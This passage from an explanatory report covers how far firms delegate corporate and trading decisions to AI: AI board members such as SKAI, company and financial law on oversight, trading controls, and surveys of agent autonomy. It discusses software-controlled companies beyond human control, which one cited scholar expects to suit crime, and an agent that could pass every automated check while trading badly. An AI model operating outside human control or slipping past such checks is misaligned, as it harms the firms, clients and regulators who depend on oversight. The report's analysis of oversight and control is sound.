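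Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, and the missing control, a $2 million limit on one account, was easy to identify afterwards. A limit that simple could not protect a company whose board let an AI system choose strategy, because a strategy can fail without breaking any rule. The board could limit how much the company commits at each stage, for example by opening three shops in a new country before signing leases for 50. Zillow could similarly have waited for more of its first homes to sell before buying thousands more, but then it would have fallen further behind Opendoor.

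## What company and financial law allow

Company law often stops a firm from making an AI system a director, but it doesn't stop human directors from accepting whatever the system proposes. Financial law goes further by limiting what trading software can do and letting regulators punish the managers responsible for it. These rules give firms good reason to keep people formally in charge, but it is less clear that the rules make those people check the AI's work.

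### AI systems with executive or board titles

A few companies have given AI systems senior titles, but these are a poor guide to what the systems can decide. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong biotechnology fund, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. The journalist Wile reported that VITAL would vote on investments as the board's sixth member. In a 2017 interview, reposted by Appier as *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, the fund's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, said that VITAL was only an observer. But he also said the board had agreed not to make any investment that VITAL didn't support, which amounts to a veto and is more powerful than one vote in six.

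The Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft made an AI system called Tang Yu a rotating chief executive in 2022. According to NetDragon (2024), Tang Yu and other "AI employees" have processed more than 300,000 approval forms, sent nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, and evaluated staff. This is operational work, and NetDragon doesn't explain when the system can reject a form by itself. A column in Mint links Tang Yu's appointment to a 10% rise in the share price over six months, but notes that revenue fell by 27.9% in the first half of 2025. Many other things affect both figures, so neither is evidence of Tang Yu's effect on the company.

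Mika, a humanoid robot, is chief executive of the rum company Dictador. Mika's tasks include finding potential clients and choosing artists to design bottle labels, according to IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot CEO Takes the Lead at Rum Company*. Dictador's European president told MaltaCEOs.mt that Mika really is the chief executive but that human executives still make the major decisions.

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in giving an AI formal authority. In September 2025, its government elected a system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that owns many of the country's largest companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights. It runs on a Kazakh language model and can draw on the board's decisions since 2008.

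SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election and the end of the year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The fund's head of digitalisation said in January 2026 that SKAI writes an opinion on each item and then votes. It had voted in favour of nearly everything, as had the other members, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). On a board of seven, one member's vote decides the outcome only if the other six are evenly split. SKAI's opinions could have influenced the other directors, but the votes can't show whether they did.

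Kazakhstan's financial regulator says that the appointment of an AI to the board of the fund Samruk-Kazyna breaches national law, according to Birchall (2026) in *Bots in the boardroom*. Under the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person (a human being) can be a director. The regulator holds that this applies to all such companies, state-owned or not, the Russian news agency TASS reports. The fund had argued that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, objects that this law covers who elects the directors but not who is eligible.

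SKAI has nevertheless stayed on Samruk-Kazyna's board. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a 2026 draft listing document for the fund's railway company, describes it as an additional member "on a pilot basis". Few people could challenge the board's decisions in court. Ospanov explains that directors can do so if they missed the meeting or voted against the decision, as can shareholders whose interests have suffered. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI.

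Ospanov points out that Kazakh directors may not delegate their functions, yet someone has to upload SKAI's documents and sign its ballot when the board votes by absentee ballot. The board voted this way for 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. Ospanov advises investors to ask for a written promise of compensation if a court cancels a decision because SKAI took part.

### Who can be a director or chief executive

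Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person. In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be a natural person. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* explain that the others can be companies or firms, because these are legal persons. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be a director in either place. Parliament has also passed a stricter rule requiring all directors to be natural persons, with some exceptions, but by August 2026 the government had brought it into force only for limited purposes.

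A British company could still appoint a second company to its board, and that company could vote however its AI system recommended. The second company would need its own human director, who would be responsible for supervising it. A 2017 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog argues for going further and letting specialist firms serve as whole boards. Such a firm could rely heavily on AI and, unlike SKAI, would have its own money and reputation to lose.

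Altman's AI chief executive would face a lower legal barrier than an AI director. The Delaware Code does not require a company's officers to be natural persons, and it lets the board or the bylaws determine their titles and duties. It does refer to the "person" who holds an office, so a court might still reject a software officer. A company listed on an American exchange would also still need a person to sign for its accounts, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify them personally. A knowingly false certificate can lead to prison.

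### How far directors can delegate

Under Delaware law, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so the directors don't have to run it themselves. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the state's Supreme Court treated an informed decision to delegate as a business judgment like any other. Courts rarely overturn such judgments if the directors were informed, honest and free of conflicts of interest. But the full board must make some decisions itself. Even a committee of directors can't change the bylaws or recommend a merger that needs shareholders' approval.

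Directors have to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without reading the agreement. The court found them grossly negligent. Directors who approved an acquisition after reading only an AI system's two-page summary could face the same criticism. But in 1986 Delaware began to let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so.

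Companies can't exempt directors from liability for acting in bad faith, for example by making no attempt to monitor a serious risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court allowed a shareholder's claim against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. A board would risk a similar claim if it received no reports on an AI system in charge of something equally important. Regular reports would probably protect directors even if they barely understood them, because shareholders would have to prove bad faith.

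The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from any other "person" whose expertise they reasonably trust and whom the company chose with care. An AI system's analysis probably counts as the finance chief's report if the finance chief presents it to the board, but a director who privately gets the same analysis from a chatbot probably isn't protected when relying on it. Directors therefore have a legal reason to want a named person to take responsibility for the AI's work.

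The bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. The collapse did much to shape English law on supervision. In 1999, a judge disqualified three of the bank's former directors and held that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it. Barings' managers had not understood how Leeson's supposedly low-risk trading could earn such large profits. A director who can't explain how the firm's AI system makes money would be in much the same position.

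### A company run by software

Some lawyers think a company could already exist without anyone in charge. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern describes how this might work with an American limited liability company (LLC), a type of business that needs no board:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. The person signs an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a certain program decides.
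3. The person leaves, so the program controls a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argues that software could gain control of most types of company in most countries. States compete for registration fees, and a company can easily move to a state with looser rules. LoPucki expects software-controlled companies to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison a program.

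The lawyer Matthew Scherer has replied that American LLC laws don't support Bayern's reading. Many of them dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, although Bayern argues that an operating agreement can sometimes override this. Identity checks are a practical obstacle too. Banks usually have to identify the people who own or control a business before opening an account for it, and since November 2025 Britain has required company directors to verify their identities.

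The dispute over LLCs without members matters more for companies meant to operate without human control than for ordinary firms. A retailer that wants an AI system to choose its markets can have its directors approve the system's choices. As long as the directors stay informed and monitor the system, company law gives courts little reason to intervene.

### Controls on automated trading

The US market access rule requires brokers that can send orders to an exchange to have automatic controls. These must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes. The broker has to control these checks itself, so it generally can't rely on a client's promise to be careful. The rule makes no exception for orders chosen by an AI agent.

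The broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. This certification is less reliable than a control that blocks an order, since the SEC found that Knight Capital's 2012 certificate confirmed only that the firm had processes for complying.

The EU's standards, in force since 2018, cover trading in which a computer decides such things as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. This definition is broad enough to include AI agents. The main requirements are:

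- **Testing:** The firm tests a trading program away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management approves its release and any substantial update.
- **Limits:** The firm's systems block orders with abnormal prices or sizes. They also stop a strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times, until a member of staff restarts it.
- **Monitoring:** Staff watch trading as it happens, and the system has to alert them within five seconds of a problem.
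- **A kill function:** The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.
- **Yearly review:** The firm checks its systems every year, including whether they could handle twice the busiest trading of the past six months.

These controls limit the damage from a faulty program whatever the fault is, so they are well suited to AI agents whose reasoning nobody fully understands. But they do little about poor judgment. An agent that bought a moderate number of overpriced shares every day would pass all the checks. Testing is also less informative for an agent built on another company's language model, because the supplier may change the model after the test.

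Corporate strategy has no equivalent of these rules. Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026), in *AI and Strategic Decisions*, find that EU law treats AI as a product that a person watches for signs of danger. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including the ability to override or stop them, but many business uses are not on the high-risk list. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect an individual. It could apply to an AI manager that dismisses a shop worker, but not to one that chooses which competitor to buy.

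### Personal responsibility in British finance

British regulators can punish individual managers as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

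A manager who relies on someone else's technology can be held personally responsible for failing to oversee the supplier. Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of the bank TSB in 2018, when a move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for not making sure that TSB properly supervised its main supplier and checked that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepted an AI supplier's assurances without proper checks could expect similar treatment.

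The FCA applied the same principle to AI in its first observations of good and poor practice from testing with firms, published in October 2026. According to Legal 500, the FCA expects firms to make senior managers personally responsible for AI systems, put controls in place before using them, and plan for failure. The FCA, the competition authority and two other regulators also said in a joint statement that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

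Regulators seem less certain about whether they need new powers. In July 2026, the Mills Review predicted that consumers would increasingly let AI agents manage their money within agreed limits. According to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), Mills told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up, and asked the government to consider whether language models such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under the FCA's rules. But in October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that the FCA was not asking for new powers yet. He acknowledged that AI tools that give only general financial information are unregulated, and thought Parliament should decide whether to change this.

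### Whether liability makes firms careful

Personal liability makes a manager careful only if punishment is likely enough and depends on how well the manager checked the AI. Suppose an AI system has a 4% chance each year of a serious failure, which a thorough human review would prevent. The review would cost the firm money and reduce the manager's bonus by £15,000 a year. If regulators act after a failure, the manager pays a fine of £80,000 and loses £1.5 million in future earnings.

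| How often regulators act after a failure | Manager's expected loss per year without the review | Manager's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | £63,200 | Keep the review |
| One time in four | £15,800 | Keep the review, by a small margin |
| One time in ten | £6,320 | Drop the review |

The manager could further reduce the risk of liability by having someone click "approve" and record a reason for each decision. This costs little, and after a failure the records would look like evidence of reasonable steps. If regulators can't tell these records from those of a thorough review, liability encourages firms to pay for the records instead of the review.

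The known cases are consistent with this concern. Knight had a signed certificate but no working limit on the account where it made its ruinous losses. Some large banks and funds reportedly refuse to let AI decide trades by itself. Liability might be part of the reason, but they also have their own money and clients to protect. Mozzarelli and Schneider doubt that a human monitor is enough for strategic decisions, partly because the work could overload that person. They want more legal attention to how people and AI reach decisions together.

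Regulators could make signatures more meaningful by requiring firms to test their reviewers with deliberately bad proposals and report the results. A bank whose reviewers approved 19 out of 20 bad trades could hardly argue that it had taken reasonable steps. Such tests would work for trades, prices and invoices, but it is hard to write an acquisition proposal that is clearly bad and still believable.

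The FCA's plan to make firms report significant AI failures and near misses could also help, because disasters are too rare for any one firm to learn from. Suppose there are 20 near misses for every disaster. Fifty firms that each had a 1% yearly chance of disaster would report about ten near misses a year, while fifty firms with half that risk would report about five. Regulators could notice the difference within a few years if firms reported honestly, but firms that expected punishment for every report would have a reason to underreport.

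### Making developers liable

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). If the act became law, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Holding the developer liable could help when the firm using the AI is too small to pay for the damage, since limited liability lets the firm's shareholders ignore losses larger than its equity. A large developer could pay much more, and only the developer can change how the model is trained. But the firm chooses the agent's goal, budget and permissions, and it would have less reason to set a spending limit if the developer alone paid for an accident. Courts could avoid this by dividing the cost according to what each party could have prevented.

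The draft also does not cover a firm's own losses, because it focuses on third parties. If an AI system recommended an acquisition that lost money, shareholders would still depend mainly on company law. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, do not cover companies' losses from bad business decisions either. They treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness, but they compensate only individuals, for harm such as injury and damaged property.

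## Surveys of what firms have delegated

Most firms say they use AI to advise people or to act within set rules, and very few say they have given it broad autonomy. The most detailed figures come from British finance, where regulators have surveyed firms four times since 2019. Other surveys give very different figures, mostly because they cover different firms or use different definitions of "agent" and "autonomy".

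### British financial firms in 2026

The Bank of England and the FCA published their latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. It was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The 196 firms that replied included banks, insurers and investment firms, but only 105 answered the full survey, which included the questions about AI agents.

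Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The table shows the levels of autonomy they reported, according to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), and the closest match for each on the scale of delegation.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Number of firms | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | 84 | AI informs or recommends |
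| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | AI acts within limits |
| Act alone but need approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 | AI acts within limits |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 | AI acts with broad autonomy |

Between 46% and 70% of the firms had an agent that could take at least some actions alone, depending on how much the last three groups overlap. News reports emphasised the 2%, but agents that act within limits also have delegated authority.

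Much of this authority probably concerned small matters. The most common agents helped staff with office work or wrote code, and only 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. This is consistent with reports that the largest trading houses do not let AI decide trades.

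The 9% may understate the interest among firms that trade, because the total includes firms such as building societies and credit brokers, which have few trades to hand over. If only 40 of the 105 firms traded regularly, nine firms would be nearly a quarter of them.

Counting firms also hides differences in size. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms considered highly important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The 2% represents about two firms. Their agents would matter far more to the financial system if the firms were two of the largest banks than if they were small payment companies.

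### Comparison with 2022 and 2024

The share of firms using AI has risen in each survey, but the surveys differ too much to show how quickly firms have delegated decisions. The table combines the 2026 results with those from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022).

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
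| Firms that replied | 71 | 118 | 196, of which 105 in full |
| Subject | Machine learning | AI | AI, including agents |
| Firms using it | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Highest level of autonomy | – | 2% of uses | 2% of firms |

The 2% in the last row is a share of AI uses in the 2024 survey and a share of firms in the 2026 survey. If 100 firms each had 50 uses for AI, and one of those uses at each firm was fully autonomous, the 2024 method would give 2% and the 2026 method would give 100%. The 2024 survey also found that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but this included older kinds of machine learning as well as language models. The 55% can't be compared with the 46% of firms whose agents acted within rules in 2026.

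Changes in which firms reply can also make AI use appear to rise or fall. Suppose 90% of large firms and 50% of small ones use AI, and neither figure changes. If large firms make up 40% of respondents in one survey and 80% in the next, reported use rises from 66% to 82%. In 2022, the regulators surveyed 168 firms, and 42% replied. The response rate was 70% among firms the Bank approached, but only 21% among those the FCA approached. The sample was skewed towards large firms and included no small fintech companies or start-ups. The regulators acknowledged that firms already using machine learning may have been more likely to reply.

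Firms' plans have been a good guide to whether they would use AI at all. In 2022, 58% used it and another 14% planned to, a total of 72%, and the 2024 survey found 75% using it. Another 10% in 2024 planned to start within three years, a total of 85%, and the 2026 survey found 86% using it. The surveys had different samples, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Firms could also be worse at predicting whether they will let AI execute trades, which is a much bigger step than starting to use it.

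### Decisions that depend on suppliers

A firm that buys an AI system also gives its supplier some control over decisions. For example, a bank might use another company's software to flag suspicious payments. The supplier chooses how to train the model and when to update it, so an update could change which customers' payments the bank blocks even if the bank has not changed its policy. The bank would probably not describe this as delegation when answering a survey.

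Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that British firms considered highly important in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier. According to Legal 500, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for these systems. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, compared with 24% for systems they had bought.

A few suppliers also serve many firms. The three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships firms reported in 2026. The closest comparable figures from earlier surveys were 44% in 2024 and 18% in 2022. 凤凰网 points out that if one of these providers releases a faulty update, many firms could miscalculate their risks on the same day. Most firms had not tested a plan for leaving a cloud provider, although many considered their cloud services both critical and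 hard to replace.

Relying on a supplier's model transfers more actual authority than the 2% figure suggests, but it differs from giving an agent broad autonomy. The model may only make recommendations, which the firm can still reject. However, the firm may not understand the model well enough to know when to reject them.

### Different samples and definitions

A British government survey found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI in early 2025, according to the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, compared with 75% in the regulators' 2024 survey. The government's figure includes property firms, and its survey found that large firms across the whole economy were more than twice as likely as small ones to have adopted AI.

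Two Hong Kong surveys from 2026 also disagree. The securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates and found that 30% used AI agents and another 25% were testing them, as HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports. Some of this use related to trading. A survey for a research centre at the Hong Kong Academy of Finance found that only 13% of financial institutions had adopted agents, though another 56% planned to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The regulator's focus on large groups probably explains much of the difference.

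The surveys differ most on autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That comes to 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the Bank's survey. But 58% lies between the 46% and 70% of British firms whose agents could take at least some actions alone. The gap may therefore come mainly from different definitions of autonomy rather than differences in what agents do.

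### What executives expect

Some companies outside finance are trying to delegate more to AI. Ransbotham and colleagues (2025), cited by Ferreira and Li, surveyed executives about using AI agents in business decisions. Among the most advanced adopters, 54% were pursuing uses in which AI decides and acts alone. Two to three times as many of these respondents expected AI to work independently and have authority over decisions in three years as said it already did.

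"Pursuing" a use can mean anything from a discussion to a working system, so the 54% doesn't show that half of these companies have delegated decisions. These companies are also the ones most committed to AI. Ferreira and Li cite the figure as evidence that independent use of AI for complex business decisions is still rare. The three-year forecast shows what these executives want to do, but a company enthusiastic about AI has probably not yet found out which of its plans will fail.

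Yotzov and colleagues (2026) found that top executives' use of AI in their own work grew by more than 50% in 2025, and that chief executives used it more often than other executives. The increase is relative, so a rise from 40% to 60% would be about that size. The most common business uses were processing data and writing text, neither of which requires giving AI authority over a decision, but the finding makes Ferreira and Li's model of a chief executive with a private AI adviser more realistic.

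*Firm Data on AI* (2026) has better data than most studies. Central banks and universities put similar questions to broad samples of senior executives in several countries, and asked them only about their own firms. The British data came from a regular survey of businesses with ten or more employees. Davis and colleagues contrast this approach with paid internet surveys, where it is unclear whether the respondents are really executives. One such survey, by McKinsey, put business use of AI at 88%.

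### What boards say

Boards appear to be considering delegation more than practising it. Birchall reports a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards. In it, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. Such a review could lead a board to delegate more decisions to AI or to list in writing those it will never delegate. The figure does not show how many boards had finished a review or what they decided.

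Reports of actual use suggest that AI plays a modest role in boardrooms. IQ-EQ, a company that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes. Lloyds Banking Group uses an AI agent to plan agendas and prepare analysis before meetings. A director at another company, which makes many acquisitions, has an AI argue against every deal. Even the chief executive of Board Intelligence, who stands to gain if boards use more AI, said that giving it a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

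### Polls that invite a yes

Some widely quoted figures come from questions that almost anyone would answer yes to. In Dataiku's 2025 survey, 94% of chief executives said that an AI agent could give business advice as good as or better than a human board member's. A chief executive could agree while thinking only of the weakest director. If each director on a board of ten independently had a 25% chance of seeming no better than AI to the chief executive, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did, even though the chief executive would usually prefer most of the board to AI. Asking about the typical director would be more informative, and asking whether AI should have a vote would be closer to asking about delegation.

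Questions about what will happen years away have a similar weakness, because respondents don't have to act on their answers. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI software. The survey found that 76% of banks expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. These decisions could include approving small loans by fixed criteria, which is much less ambitious than choosing how much risk the whole bank should take.

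The same survey found that 63% of the leaders would be willing to use a model whose decisions they could not explain if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity. This fits the concern that profit will lead firms to accept less oversight. But the question mentions the benefits of such a model and not the consequences of a failure, so the 63% figure probably overstates how many banks would actually use one.

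### Anthropic's measure of its own work

A company can also examine its own records instead of asking executives for their impressions. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, so Claude could lead a project without having the final say over it.

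Anthropic sells Claude, and its own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Those ratings may overstate how much of a project an AI led. But simple mislabelling is unlikely to explain the rise. If the models had mislabelled 10% of human-led work as led by Claude, the February figure would also have been about 10%, assuming Anthropic rated both months the same way.

Anthropic is far from typical, since its staff built the system they supervise and can check code more easily than a retailer can check a plan to expand into Poland. Still, surveys can become outdated quickly. Anthropic's estimated figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, while British regulators repeat their survey about every two years.

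### Why financial firms are cautious

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three meetings with regulated firms about what was slowing their use of AI. One was for British-focused banks, one for the largest global banks and one for insurers. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) does not name the speakers, who gave several reasons:

- **Internal checks:** The staff who review risks were cautious, partly because few of them had the necessary AI skills and partly because firms wanted to be able to prove that they had met regulators' expectations.
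- **Opaque models:** Banks have traditionally checked a model by studying how it turns inputs into outputs, which no longer works well for complex AI.
- **Suppliers:** Contract negotiations were slow because some AI companies did not know the rules that financial firms must follow.
- **Data and foreign rules:** Data protection assessments took time, and differences between countries made it harder to use one system everywhere.

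Participants disagreed about whether their risk staff were too cautious. Most did not want detailed new rules for AI, and they supported the regulators' general approach. Firms' wish to prove compliance makes sense where regulators can hold individual managers responsible, but the firms were speaking to their regulator and so had a reason to emphasise it.

Most of these obstacles could shrink without AI becoming any safer. Firms can hire more specialists, and suppliers can learn the rules and offer standard contracts. Firms might then delegate more even though they still could not explain their models. Several participants suggested relying less on understanding a model and more on testing it, monitoring its results and limiting what it can do.

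They also questioned whether a person can stay involved in everything an agent does. Hong Kong's securities regulator takes a similar view, according to HK01. It wants controls that match an AI system's permissions and potential impact, and does not insist that a person approve every action. If other regulators follow, the share of firms reporting some autonomy could rise quickly, because firms could drop approval steps they keep only to satisfy the rules.

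### Why the figures may be too low or too high

Surveys miss delegation when people approve an AI's proposals without examining them, because the firm can still truthfully report that a person makes every decision. The FCA seems concerned about such approvals. In October 2026 it called for meaningful human oversight instead of a box-ticking exercise, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. It had found firms that started using AI tools before deciding who could challenge their decisions.

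Head offices may not know about all the AI systems their staff use. In the survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 92% of banking leaders said that at least one language model in their institution had been developed or was operating outside formal controls. SAS sells software for controlling AI, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. But the Bank's survey also found gaps in oversight. Although 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

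The 9% figure measures a new kind of delegation and also omits what firms handed over to older software years ago. Firms may not call their order-splitting programs AI agents, so a firm could answer that no agent executes its trades even though software executes most of them.

Companies that want to look modern may overstate how much they have delegated, for example by calling a chatbot an agent or counting a pilot project with three users as deployment. Executives who have told investors that they are transforming the business with AI have a reason to say the same in a survey. Firms answering a regulator are more likely to understate their agents' autonomy, because broad autonomy might attract an inspection. The Bank's 2% could therefore be too low, while figures from polls by companies that sell AI are more likely to be too high.

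Regulators could avoid some of these problems by asking firms for the largest payment, trade or refund that an AI system can complete before a person sees it, instead of asking how autonomous the system is. A bank whose agent can refund £50 and one whose agent can trade £5 million might both say that their agents act within limits, but regulators could tell them apart by these amounts. Regulators could also check the amount a firm reports against the settings in its payment and trading systems.
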